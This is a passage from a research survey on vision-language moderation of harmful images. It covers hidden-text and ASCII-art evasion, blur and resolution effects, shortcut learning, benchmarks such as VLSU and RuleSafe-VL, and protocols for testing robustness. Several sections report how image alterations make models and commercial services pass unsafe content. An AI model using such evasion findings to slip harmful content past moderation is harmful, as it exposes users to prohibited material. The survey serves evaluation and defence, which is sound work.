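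Li and colleagues divided Qwen's encoder into early, middle and late layers and trained one part at a time. For compositional and luminance-modulated text, training the early layers worked almost as well as training the whole encoder, and much better than training the middle or late layers. For object-formed text, the choice of layers made little difference.

Early layers process edges and brightness, and later layers combine them into objects, so the result suggests that the encoder loses or weakens the large shape near the start. It doesn't prove that only the early layers are faulty, because changing them also changes what every later layer receives. Training the early layers therefore has more influence over the final output.

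Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training probes on the vectors inside Qwen3.5-9B's encoder. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.96 to 0.98 at detecting whether a picture contained hidden text, but at most 0.72 at identifying Chinese characters and 0.61 at identifying Latin letters. When the researchers gave the probe only the tokens that covered the character, its best score rose only to 0.77.

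So the encoder detects that something is there but represents its identity poorly. This differs from the earlier finding that models usually encode an object's color or material even when they answer wrongly. When Peng and colleagues trained only the language model, the score on the moderation images rose from 26.5 to 29.3. Training only the encoder raised it to 71.1, and training both raised it to 88.6.

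### When does a smaller image help?

Li and colleagues also found that shrinking the pictures helped untrained models read compositional and luminance-modulated text. Their selection of images probably exaggerates the benefit. They ranked candidates by a score that favored pictures a text-reading program read poorly at full size but well when shrunk, and discarded those with low scores. This comparison was only part of the score, which also included visual quality and how well the picture matched its description.

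Blurring the hateful pictures and then increasing the contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. But these pictures have a similar bias, since a third of them were included only because annotators could see the message after blurring or shrinking them.

Selection can't be the whole explanation, because İncidelen and colleagues found a much larger effect without choosing images this way. Peng and colleagues tested what causes it. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, but it also reduces the number of tokens, and either change might help. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on the moderation images with and without blur:

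| Image tokens | Little or no blur | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| About 400 | 26.4 | 39.3 |
| 64 | 29.2 | 67.0 |

Blur helped even with the same number of tokens, and using fewer tokens without the extra blur hardly changed the score. Fine detail therefore seems to be the main obstacle. The two effects aren't fully separate, because producing the 64-token version also removed some detail. Changing only the contrast helped much less.

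In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, Hua and West (2026) looked for the size at which detection fails. ASCII art is a picture made of typed characters, so the small characters can be read separately from the large word they form. Hua and West tested eight VLMs on harmful words in English and Chinese, at ten sizes and with eight types of small character.

Detection fell significantly as the picture grew in 37 of the 62 analysable combinations of model and character type, and rose significantly in none of the 62. Averaged over all sizes and models, detection was 45% when solid blocks formed the large word, but 6% when the small characters spelled English words. At full size, Gemini 3 Flash detected 60% of the large English words formed from solid blocks and none of those formed from smaller English words.

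These results fit the idea that readable local detail interferes with recognizing the overall shape. When the small characters were Chinese words, the two Chinese models in the study, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B, detected 69% of the large words at the smallest size and none at the three largest. The other six models' detection rate fell from 36% to between 11% and 13%. Hua and West suggest that Chinese text interferes more with models that read Chinese better, but two models are too few to test this.

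No single size worked for every model. Hua and West fitted a curve to each combination to estimate the size at which detection would be 50%. For Grok 4.1 Fast, whose results barely changed with size, one estimate had a 95% confidence interval from −56 to 43 on a scale that ran only from 0.1 to 1.

Their percentages measure how often models answered "negative" when asked whether a picture's emotional tone was positive, negative or neutral, rather than how often they detected harm. The researchers therefore counted it as a failure when a model read a swear word but called the picture neutral. The test used only 20 words per language and one prompt. It included no harmless words, so it couldn't show whether models answered "negative" too readily.

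Even when a hidden shape becomes visible, the classifier must still decide whether it is harmful. Chen and Soydaner tested simple filters, such as blur, on hateful pictures and harmless digits from the collection by Qu and colleagues. They used CLIP without further training and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful pictures flagged and the share of harmless ones passed. No single filter scored above about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining several views of each picture worked better, but it requires extra processing and, in their system, a library of known messages.

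## When do models judge by surface cues instead of content?

Vision-language models sometimes judge an image by a word, object or setting that often accompanies harm, and overlook what makes the image harmful or harmless. Tests on clear images support this, although they rarely measure how often it happens. It is much less certain that blur, compression or occlusion makes models rely on such cues more.

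### How a model learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule that works well on the usual tests but fails when conditions change. The term spread after Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues published *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* in 2020. A model can learn a shortcut whenever a surface cue nearly always predicts the right answer in its training images.

Suppose a policy prohibits images of assaults but allows images of medical treatment. A developer trains a harm classifier on 1,000 photos that all show blood:

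| | In a clinic | On a street |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment (harmless) | 480 | 20 |
| Assault (harmful) | 20 | 480 |

The rule "blood in a clinic is harmless, and blood on a street is harmful" is correct for 960 of these photos. The classifier could learn this rule instead of the harder distinction between treating someone and attacking them. It would then label every photo of an assault in a clinic as harmless, even a sharp one with the attacker in plain view, and flag every photo of first aid on a street. Its accuracy would still be 96% on a test set with the same proportions, but it would drop to 50% if the four groups were equal in size.

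Waterbirds, a standard research dataset, has the same structure. It contains land birds and water birds, each on both land and water backgrounds. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which presents a training method called PURGE, used the dataset to test CLIP, the model behind many older harm classifiers. CLIP correctly identified the type of bird in 90.8% of all photos, but in only 44.9% of those in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

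A classifier can reasonably use the setting as evidence. Many policies make an exception for medical images, and if a photo showed only blood and a clinic, "treatment" would be the best guess (480 out of 500 in this example). The classifier makes a mistake when it lets the setting outweigh visible evidence of an attack.

### Two claims that need different evidence

The idea that poor images lead models to judge by surface cues combines two premises:

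1. Models use surface cues.
2. They use them more when the image is worse.

To support the first premise, a tester has to change either the cue or the harmful content and keep the other fixed. If a model flags 90% of assaults on streets but only 70% of otherwise similar assaults in clinics, the setting changes the flagging rate by 20 percentage points. To support the second premise, the tester has to repeat the comparison on worse images and find a larger effect. The table shows two invented results.

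| | Street assaults flagged | Clinic assaults flagged | Average | Effect of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points |
| Blurred, result A | 70% | 50% | 60% | 20 points |
| Blurred, result B | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 points |

Blur lowers average recall by 20 points in both results, but the model relies more on the setting only in result B. A drop in accuracy therefore proves neither premise, because blur can cause errors by removing information. A drop in visual gain, the benefit a model gets from seeing the picture, shows that the image helps less, but it doesn't show what the model used instead.

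### Trigger words in memes

Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined why models make errors in a real harm-classification task. They gave 250 hateful and 250 harmless memes to four older models: LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model had to label the meme and justify its answer, once with only instructions and once with three worked examples. The researchers then read the justifications by hand.

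LLaVA flagged a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish" and described its text as derogatory toward a religion, while Claude reported offensive stereotypes. The meme contained neither, so Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the word alone triggered both verdicts.

They also describe correct labels given for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o mini flagged a racist meme, but it justified the label by criticising a standard joke format and ignored the phrase that made the meme racist. LLaVA flagged a misogynistic meme by citing a phrase that wasn't in it. Both answers would count as correct in an accuracy score, although a small change to either meme might have reversed the label.

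These examples show what such errors look like, but there are only one or two of each kind, and the study gives no count of how often they occur. The method section describes a review of misclassified memes. That review would not have included correct labels with poor justifications, so it is unclear how thoroughly the researchers searched for them.

The justifications are also weak evidence of what caused the verdicts, because models can explain them wrongly. Replacing "Jewish" with a neutral word and running the meme again would have been a better test. The region-masking experiments described earlier come closer to this.

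For all four models, missed hateful memes outnumbered wrongly flagged harmless ones, so oversensitivity to words can't have been the main problem in this test. Given only instructions, Qwen missed about 66% of the hateful memes and flagged 14% of the harmless ones. Claude's precision and recall without examples are consistent with each other only if it gave no usable answer for more than a quarter of the memes, which the study doesn't mention, or if the published figures contain an error.

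Small models may also react to an object's name and overlook the word "not". Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, asked models whether it was true that something visible in a photo was *not* shown. SmolVLM2-500M, which has half a billion parameters, wrongly answered yes in 198 of 200 trials. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered no in 86% of trials on one dataset and 49% on another. A general tendency to say yes would produce the same errors, so the test doesn't prove that SmolVLM2 ignored "not". Either weakness would matter in moderation, because many policies contain exceptions that depend on words like "not".

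### Harmless parts that are harmful together

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apple researchers, tested 17 VLMs on 8,187 pairs, each consisting of an image and a message to a chatbot. People labelled the image, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. In one example, a photo of a rooftop comes with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. Each part is harmless alone, but together they suggest the user may be thinking of self-harm.

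Models classified about 90% of pairs correctly when the image, the text and their combination were all unsafe, but only about 20% to 55% when the image and text were each safe and their combination was unsafe. Models also tended to call a safe or borderline pair unsafe if either part was unsafe, for example when an educational question accompanied a disturbing historical image. Both patterns would appear if models judged the image and text separately and gave little weight to their combined meaning.

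In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly when given each separately. At that rate, a model that classified 65% of pairs correctly, as Gemini 2.5 did, would make this kind of error on about 12% of all pairs. The paper doesn't name the model behind the 34% figure, and the shares differed between models. In 41% of GPT-4o's errors, the model had misclassified both the image and the text.

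Failure to recognise the image or the text can't fully explain the errors in that 34%. But those errors don't prove that the model relied on a surface cue, because it may have understood both parts and failed to infer what they mean together. A direct test would pair the same photo with different messages and compare the verdicts, but *VLSU* uses each image only once.

Palaskar and colleagues also found that models' verdicts on image-text pairs agreed more closely with their verdicts on the text alone than on the image alone. They conclude that models underuse images. But the dataset's labels explain part of this pattern. A pair with unsafe text is always labeled unsafe, while a pair with an unsafe image may be only borderline, so even a perfect model's verdicts on pairs would often match its verdicts on the text.

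### Reaching a verdict without applying the policy

In the clinic example, a moderator has to recognize that the photo shows blood and an attack, and understand that the medical exception doesn't cover the attack. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested these skills separately in *RuleSafe-VL*. They divided policies published by platforms such as Meta and YouTube into 93 simple rules and identified 92 relations between them, such as one rule overriding another or applying only if another is met. They then collected 2,166 image-text pairs about nudity, dangerous behavior or graphic injury.

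The ten models had four tasks:

- finding which rules a post meets
- working out how the rules in a policy affect one another
- judging whether there is enough information for a verdict
- giving a verdict once the researchers supplied the missing audience or purpose, such as medical education

The table shows results for six of the models. The first four columns give macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the possible answers so that common answers don't dominate. The last column gives the percentage of posts the model got right under every audience and purpose tested.

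| Model | Finding rules | Relating rules | Enough information? | Verdict with context | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.6 | 62.6 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 | 37.1 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 6.0 |
| LLaVAGuard-7B | 55.9 | 4.7 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 13.8 |
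| Human experts | 91.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 84.2 |

LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for moderation, had the highest score for rules about visible or written content (83.7), but scored only 35.9 on rules about purpose and 4.7 on relations between rules. Lu and colleagues suggest that moderation training can improve the recognition of harmful content without teaching a model how a policy works. The results are consistent with this, but they compare LLaVAGuard with a Qwen model of the same size, which may differ from it in more than moderation training.

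The task of relating rules uses only the policy's text, so a low score on it can't be caused by low image quality or trouble interpreting images.

The last column comes closest to testing the first premise, because the post stays the same while the audience or purpose changes. No model got every verdict right for more than 35.4% of posts. This figure is low partly because a single wrong verdict is enough for a post to fail. If a model gets two thirds of individual verdicts right and its errors are independent, it will get three in a row right only about 30% of the time. The result shows that models handle context inconsistently, but not which cues they follow instead.

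Lu and colleagues argue that a model can reach the right label through superficial cues, so high label accuracy is weak evidence that it applied the policy. Their main results make this plausible but don't include how often a model gave the right verdict after choosing the wrong rules. The comparison between models may also slightly favor Claude, because a Claude 4.6 model helped produce the provisional labels that experts later checked.

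The scores for judging whether a post gives enough information are especially relevant to poor images. About 58% of the posts lacked necessary information. Random guessing would score about 50, and always answering "not enough information" would score about 37. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored close to these values. The missing information was the audience or purpose, not visual detail, so models might do better or worse when the image itself is unclear.

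### Context without the object

The PURGE study tests the first premise in a more controlled way, although with everyday objects instead of harm. The researchers sorted photos by whether they contained an object, such as a boat, and its usual context, such as water, and then asked models whether the object was there. When the boat is absent, every "yes" is an error, so more errors on photos with water than on photos without it suggest that the water influenced the answer.

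The table shows the percentage of wrong "yes" answers when the object was absent, before and after PURGE training. The results are for the version of PURGE that did best in this test.

| Model | Before: context present | Before: context absent | After: context present | After: context absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68 | 55 | 41 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 | 42 | 37 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53 | 42 | 42 | 32 |

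Before training, the usual context raised the error rate by 11 to 13 percentage points. This supports the first premise, but the models also made many errors without the context, so the context can't explain most of their errors. This increase may also overstate the typical effect because, for each object, the researchers chose the context most strongly linked to the model's errors.

PURGE trains a model to keep its answers on about 8,000 images and to stop giving its wrong answers on about 8,000 others. In the version shown here, training makes the model more likely to answer "yes" for a boat without water and less likely to for water without a boat. In a separate test on pictures with the context but not the object, the rate of wrong "yes" answers fell from 56–65% to 12–23%. PURGE interprets this as less reliance on context.

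The four-group results are less clear. Errors fell by similar amounts with and without the context, so the effect of the context hardly changed. It went from 13 points to 11 for LLaVA and from 11 to 10 for Qwen3.5, and it stayed the same for Qwen3-VL. The training made the models better in general at recognizing when an object was absent. They also got better at recognizing objects that were present, so they hadn't simply learned to answer no. The photos came from the same collection as the training photos, so the gains may be smaller on photos from other sources.

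The untrained models' results on POPE, an existing test of whether models report absent objects, also don't fit the explanation. POPE has three versions with increasingly misleading context, and the untrained models did best on the most misleading one, where they should have done worst. LLaVA's accuracy was 67.2% on the least misleading version and 77.6% on the most misleading. This raises doubts about how the researchers measured the untrained models, and therefore about the size of PURGE's benefit.

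### Missing evidence is a different fault

PURGE reports errors that its training didn't correct. They involved a small spoon partly covered by other objects, a bird that fills a tiny part of the picture, a partly hidden snowboard that blends into the snow, and a distant baseball glove. The paper attributes these errors to weak visual evidence, which removing a shortcut can't strengthen. The method also leaves the vision encoder unchanged, so it can't restore details that the encoder didn't record.

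The same distinction applies to the clinic photo. If the attacker's fist is clearly visible and the model labels the photo harmless because of the hospital bed, the fault is a learned shortcut, and training on more varied photos may help. If the fist is only a few pixels wide or behind a curtain, the model lacks the necessary evidence. The model may give the same wrong answer in both cases.

The two faults can also interact, because context is most useful when an object is hard to see. In three tests totaling 10,400 questions, PURGE corrected 2,746 of LLaVA's errors and introduced 44 new ones, mostly involving small, distant, covered or ambiguous objects. Context may have helped the model guess these correctly before, although the study doesn't test this directly.

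### Do worse images increase the use of cues?

Erol's study appears to address the second premise, since its subtitle refers to failures of compressed VLMs "under visual corruption". It compares SmolVLM2-500M with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that stores its numbers with four bits each to save memory. Both models answered 2,000 questions about photos from a dataset called VQAv2 and wrote captions for 2,000 photos from another called COCO. The study divides errors into three main types:

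- Object blindness means that the model fails to identify a prominent object.
- Semantic drift means that the model identifies the right kind of object but gets a detail wrong, such as its color or what it is doing.
- Prior bias means that the model gives an answer that would be typical of such a scene but is wrong for this image.

Prior bias is the closest of these error types to judging by a surface cue. GPT-4o sorted 100 errors by type for each model on each dataset, 400 in total. The paper's percentages cover only the three main types, but the counts below, calculated from those percentages, include all 400 errors.

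| Type of error | SmolVLM2, questions | Qwen2.5-VL, questions | SmolVLM2, captions | Qwen2.5-VL, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object blindness | 19 (26.4%) | 15 (27.8%) | 41 (46.6%) | 16 (17.2%) |
| Semantic drift | 50 (69.4%) | 28 (51.9%) | 47 (53.4%) | 77 (82.8%) |
| Prior bias | 3 (4.2%) | 11 (20.4%) | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial and other errors | 28 | 46 | 12 | 7 |

All 400 errors came from clear images. To test blur, Erol moderately blurred 100 images that both models had handled correctly, and each model then got three wrong. The study doesn't sort these six errors by type, and six would be too few to estimate how common each type is among errors on blurred images, so it can't show whether blur increases prior bias.

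The shares for clear images are also uncertain because GPT-4o received only the question, the official answer and the model's answer, without the image. If a photo shows a green banana and the model says it is yellow, the model may have misread the color (semantic drift) or guessed from what bananas usually look like (prior bias). GPT-4o can't tell which from the text alone. The caption errors are even less reliable because a caption counted as correct if it shared a single content word with the official one, so a good caption in different words could count as a failure.

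None of these five studies varies a surface cue and image quality together, so none directly tests the second premise. There is still good reason to expect it to hold for some cues, because moderate blur can hide a fist or a small knife while leaving a hospital bed and white walls recognisable. Even an ideal classifier would then give the setting more weight, since it would be the best evidence left. The error would be to confidently classify the photo as harmless when it no longer shows enough to decide. How confidence changes on corrupted images is a separate question.

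Low image quality may instead weaken the effect of written cues. If a model wrongly flags a harmless meme because it contains the word "Jewish", blurring the word until it is unreadable may remove the false alarm. But if the operator also supplies a transcript, the model can still read the word while the blur makes the picture that could put it in context harder to interpret, so the model may rely on the word more.

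## How can a moderation system be tested for these failures?

A tester can run clean and altered versions of the same images through a moderation system, then count how many verdicts change in each direction. The results are hard to interpret unless the set includes harmless images, the tester knows how often verdicts change by chance, and people have checked what the altered images still show. Many of the studies above lacked at least one of these.

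### Everyday damage and deliberate attack

The method comes from work on an older kind of image classifier. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to the test photos of ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition. Saxena and colleagues later adapted ImageNet-C's scoring method for VLMs.

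Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness, the weighted average defined earlier, from adversarial robustness, which measures the worst case:

adversarial robustness = lowest accuracy under any small change that an attacker could choose

The test described here measures only corruption robustness.

They also measured stability, the probability that a classifier gives the same answer before and after a small change, whether or not the answer is right. Their test used sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture changed slightly at each step, for example by sliding one pixel to the left. Stability is no substitute for accuracy, because a harm classifier that passed every image would be perfectly stable. (Hendrycks and Dietterich use "flip rate" for a ratio to an older model's flips, so their figures aren't comparable with flip rates as defined here.)

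### Setting up the test

For a moderation system, the test has six steps:

1. Choose harmful images and closely matched harmless ones in every harm category.
2. Fix the policy, the prompt, the decision threshold and the rule for refusals.
3. Run the unaltered images more than once to see how often verdicts change by chance.
4. Alter copies of all the images in graded steps, and send them through the platform's real upload process.
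5. Have people label the altered images again.
6. Report recall, the false-positive rate and flips in both directions for each harm category.

The harmless images matter as much as the harmful ones, because a test without them can't reveal false alarms. In a December 2024 consultation about tools that detect terrorism and child sexual abuse content, the UK regulator Ofcom described harmless data as a control group. It proposed including extra "near-neighbours", meaning permitted content that shares important features with prohibited content. Its examples were religious content for terrorism and adult pornography for child abuse. A photo of a hate emblem in a display case would be a near-neighbor of a profile picture with the same emblem under the museum policy discussed earlier.

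The harmful and harmless photos should also match in source and quality. If the harmful photos were all small screenshots and the harmless ones all professional pictures, a classifier could separate them by sharpness alone. Blurring both groups would then remove a difference in sharpness that has nothing to do with harm.

Testing on a few hundred harmless images gives only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. If a system flags none of 500, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 wrongly flagged images per million harmless ones.

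The threshold has to stay fixed because a different one can change the conclusion. In the NudeNet noise test described earlier, Komaei Koma and colleagues report that confidence fell from 0.77 on clean pictures to 0.68, 0.51 and 0.25 as the standard deviation of the noise rose to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. At the middle noise level, a picture with these scores would count as a detection with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.6. A tester should therefore choose the threshold on separate images before seeing any results.

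Some services return labels instead of scores, so the tester has to decide what counts as a flag. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found that simple alterations changed some verdicts from unsafe to safe on services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. OpenAI's verdicts were more stable for some types of harm than for others. The researchers counted any moderation label from Amazon as unsafe, but required Google's service to rate a category as "likely" or "very likely". Some of the differences between the services may come from these rules.

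Reruns of the unaltered images should use the same files and settings as the main test, so that they measure chance reversals like those that complicated the meme-masking experiment. The tester should also record the model version, since a provider may replace the model during the test.

A tester who blurs a photo and sends it straight to the model skips the platform's own compression and resizing. The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime in the UK, made a related point in its response to the consultation. According to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 7* (2026), the agency suggested that assessors may need to examine the whole process, because several tools together could affect the results. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

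Testing the clean images both directly and after upload shows how much the platform's own processing reduces accuracy. Even the file format can degrade images. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noisy images were slightly compressed as well.

The corruption strengths should cover the range the platform receives, in steps small enough to show where verdicts begin to change. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions used in the test, and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. A model trained on them may score well only because it has learned to handle those particular kinds of damage.

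### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 500 harmful photos through a system, first clean and then blurred. These figures are invented.

| | Flagged after blur | Missed after blur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged when clean | 380 | 60 | 440 |
| Missed when clean | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 395 | 105 | 500 |

Recall falls from 88% to 79%. The system loses 60 detections and gains 15, so its flip rate is 75 out of 500, or 15%.

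McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain the fall. It ignores the 425 photos whose verdicts stayed the same. If blur had no effect on recall, each of the 75 changed verdicts would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin, and the tester would expect about 37 or 38 of each. The statistic measures how far the real split is from an even one:

(60 − 15)² ÷ (60 + 15) = 2,025 ÷ 75 = 27

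Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value of 27 or more about one time in five million. When only a couple of dozen verdicts change, calculating the coin-toss odds exactly is safer than using this approximation.

A high value shows that an effect is probably real but doesn't measure its size. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in recall is about 5.7 to 12.3 percentage points. Two separate sets of 500 photos with the same recall figures would give a wider interval, about 4.4 to 13.6 points, because differences between the sets would add uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the photos are independent. If the 500 photos were frames from 20 videos, the real uncertainty would be much greater.

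Alecci and colleagues instead took only the images that a service had flagged when clean and measured the share it passed once they were altered. In the example, that is 60 out of 440, or 13.6%. They used each service's own decisions as the baseline because a dataset's labels may not match the service's policy. This separates stability from accuracy, but the measure leaves out the 15 gains, so it doesn't show the loss of recall.

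It also counts random changes between runs as failures, a weakness it shares with the noise test in *UnsafeBench*. If a second run of the clean photos lost 12 detections and gained 12 others, recall wouldn't change, but a tester who kept only the 440 flagged photos would record 12 failures.

The tester should build the same table for the harmless photos. Suppose the system flags 25 of 500 clean, matched harmless photos, a false-positive rate of 5%. If it flags only 10 after they are blurred, it may be flagging fewer photos of every kind, and a lower threshold for blurred photos could recover some of the lost recall. If it flags 50, blur has made it worse at telling harmful photos from harmless ones. Moving the threshold would then reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

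Recall and the false-positive rate carry over from a test set to a platform more easily than precision does, because precision depends on how common harm is. If the system flagged 395 of the 500 harmful photos and 25 of the 500 harmless ones, 94% of the flagged photos would be harmful. On a platform where one photo in 1,000 is harmful, the same two rates would give a precision of about 1.6%. Ofcom noted in its consultation that test sets may need a much higher proportion of harmful content than most services carry.

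### What people can still see

Blur may have erased the harmful detail from some of the 60 lost photos. To check, several people should label the altered images as harmful, harmless or impossible to tell, without knowing the original labels or the system's verdicts. Each person should see only one version of each photo, since anyone who has seen the clear version may remember what it showed. The images should appear at about the size users see.

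Suppose these labellers still recognise the harm in 460 of the 500 blurred photos and can't tell in the other 40.

| | Photos | Flagged clean | Flagged after blur | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm still recognisable | 460 | 408 | 385 | 36 | 13 |
| Impossible to tell | 40 | 32 | 10 | 24 | 2 |

On the 460 recognisable photos, recall falls from 88.7% to 83.7%. The loss is 5 points instead of 9, but McNemar's statistic is still 10.8, so the drop is still unlikely to be due to chance. The other 40 photos should be reported separately, because leaving them out would hide a problem that the platform will face every day. Whether the system should pass such photos or send them to a reviewer is a policy decision.

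This step is hard to automate. Alecci and colleagues limited the damage in their graded tests using a score that compares the structure of two images at several scales. Such a score describes the whole image, so it could barely change even if the 60-pixel symbol in the earlier example became unreadable.

### Covering the evidence, then something else

Covering one region of a photo at a time can show which part the verdict depended on, provided that the tester also covers a harmless region of equal size as a control. Blur can't show this because it affects the whole photo. People first outline all the harmful evidence and check that none remains visible once it is covered. If the policy applies to what viewers can see, the correct verdict on the photo with the evidence covered is "harmless". The table assumes that the system flagged the original photo.

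| Verdict with evidence covered | Verdict with harmless region covered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmful | The verdict depended on the region containing the evidence |
| Harmful | Harmful | Something other than the evidence is enough to produce a flag |
| Harmless | Harmless | Covering either region changes the verdict, so the evidence may have had no special role |
| Harmful | Harmless | The "harmless" region mattered more than the evidence, or one verdict changed by chance |

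As the earlier example of the raised hand showed, even the result in the first row doesn't prove that the system recognised the harm.

The second row is the clearest warning, because the system flags a photo that no longer contains anything prohibited. The system may be reacting to the setting or to a caption that describes the hidden content, or it may treat the cover itself as a sign of harm, since people often put black bars over nudity. To check this, the tester can put the same cover on matched harmless photos. If the system flags those too, the likely cause is the cover or a general tendency to flag.

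The tester can repeat the experiment, filling the covered region in turn with plain gray, the average color of the surrounding area, heavy blur, and a computer-generated continuation of the background. Each fill has a weakness. For example, blur may leave a recognisable outline, and a generated background may contain new objects. A result that holds for all four is unlikely to be caused by any one of them. The tester should also try covering several harmless regions, because a patch of empty sky is a weaker control than a face.

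Suppose the system missed the original photo. If it flags the photo only when the harmless region is covered, this suggests that the region had distracted it. If it flags the photo when the evidence is covered, whether or not it also flags the other version, the cover is a more likely cause of the flag than the photo. If it flags neither version, neither region explains the miss, and the tester has to try an enlarged crop or a direct question instead.

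Results from a single photo can mislead, so counts across many photos matter more. Suppose that out of 100 flagged photos, 70 fall in the first row of the table, 15 in the second, 10 in the third and 5 in the fourth. Covering the evidence then removed 80 flags, while covering a harmless region of the same size removed 15. The difference of 65 estimates the effect of hiding the evidence itself. The system also still flagged 20 photos after the evidence was covered, and a test that counted only changed verdicts would leave out these false alarms.

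### Why one average is not enough

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, on 15 kinds of image corruption. On average, it made 4% more errors than an older model, AlexNet, so the two looked almost equally robust. Under JPEG compression, it made 34% more errors, although it was slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean photos. A platform that compressed every upload and relied on the average would have underestimated how much worse SqueezeNet would perform.

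An average can also make the riskier system look better. If one classifier loses 1 point of recall under 14 alterations and 40 points under the fifteenth, its average loss is 3.6 points. Another that loses 4 points under each of the 15 has a slightly worse average but no large failure. Wang and colleagues criticise many robustness studies of VLMs for reporting overall performance without separating the types of corruption.

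Accuracy on clean images is also not enough to show that a system is robust. Erol cites MMRobustBench, a benchmark that applied 14 corruptions to seven sets of general tasks, in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

Overall recall can also hide failures in a single harm category. The 60 lost detections in the worked example could be 12 in each of five categories, or 50 in self-harm and 10 across the other four. If each category had 100 photos, recall for self-harm could have fallen by up to 50 points while overall recall fell by only 9. Ofcom's consultation proposed stratified sampling, which means dividing the data into groups and drawing from each, so that the test includes every relevant kind of content.

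Detailed results bring a risk of false discoveries. Testing fifteen corruptions at five strengths in five categories gives 375 comparisons. Even if none of the corruptions had an effect, about 19 comparisons would appear statistically significant by chance at the usual one-in-20 threshold. A tester can limit this risk by naming the most important comparisons in advance and repeating any surprising result on new photos.

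### Official standards and images that few may hold

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annexes 8-9* (2026) covers parts of this protocol, though only for tools that detect terrorism or child sexual abuse. It lists the evidence a developer might have to supply to have a tool accredited. Developers must report the false-positive rate. The sample questions cover performance on images of different resolution and color depth, whether several moderators checked the labels, how the tool compares with human judgment in difficult cases, and how the developer tests updates before releasing them.

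The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 10* (2026) require 80% of the available points for performance metrics. For each question, assessors would award 5 points for comprehensive evidence, 1 for limited evidence and none for inadequate or misleading evidence. Only one of the five sample questions on performance metrics concerns the characteristics of the input, such as resolution. A developer with full marks on the other four would have 20 points out of 25, exactly 80%, and could meet this requirement without adequate evidence about low-resolution images. Ofcom describes the questions as illustrative, so the real list may differ. The points are for the quality of the evidence, and the draft sets no minimum recall or maximum false-positive rate.

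The UK government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September, following advice from Ofcom that favored auditing developers' evidence. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns.

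Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), written by the consultancy PUBLIC, describes the obstacles to testing tools on real child-abuse images. Much of this material is illegal to hold without a specific legal defence, and few organisations are eligible to handle it. Interviewees preferred to keep such images on a secure local system instead of a cloud service. PUBLIC estimated that setting up an accreditation scheme with independent testing would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million, compared with £233,000 to £1.8 million for audits alone. The National Crime Agency suggested that testing every tool on the same real images could build trust, but asked who could lawfully supply, check and store them.

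Outside researchers therefore can't run the full protocol on some of the most serious content. They can measure false alarms on similar but lawful images, such as adult pornography. But a system's recall on those images is a poor guide to how much child-abuse material it misses, because sensitivity to image damage can differ between harm categories. Organisations with lawful access could publish tables of lost and gained detections without releasing any images. Keeping the images private would also prevent developers from training on them, which is why Ofcom's consultation considered a withheld test set.

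## What reduces the failures, and at what cost?

Zooming in on parts of an image, training on altered images and sending unclear cases to people can all reduce misses. These methods add computing time, false alarms or work for reviewers, and the studies that propose them seldom measure these drawbacks in full.

### Checking an image part by part

The moderation method in *VModA* (May 2025) combines several remedies that need no new training. It works in seven steps:

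1. A super-resolution model, which enlarges a picture and fills in plausible fine detail, brings the longer side to 2,048 pixels. If the VLM can't accept an image that large, the system shrinks it again.
2. One program lists the objects, people and scenery in the picture, and another draws boxes around them.
3. The VLM extracts any text and judges it against the policy.
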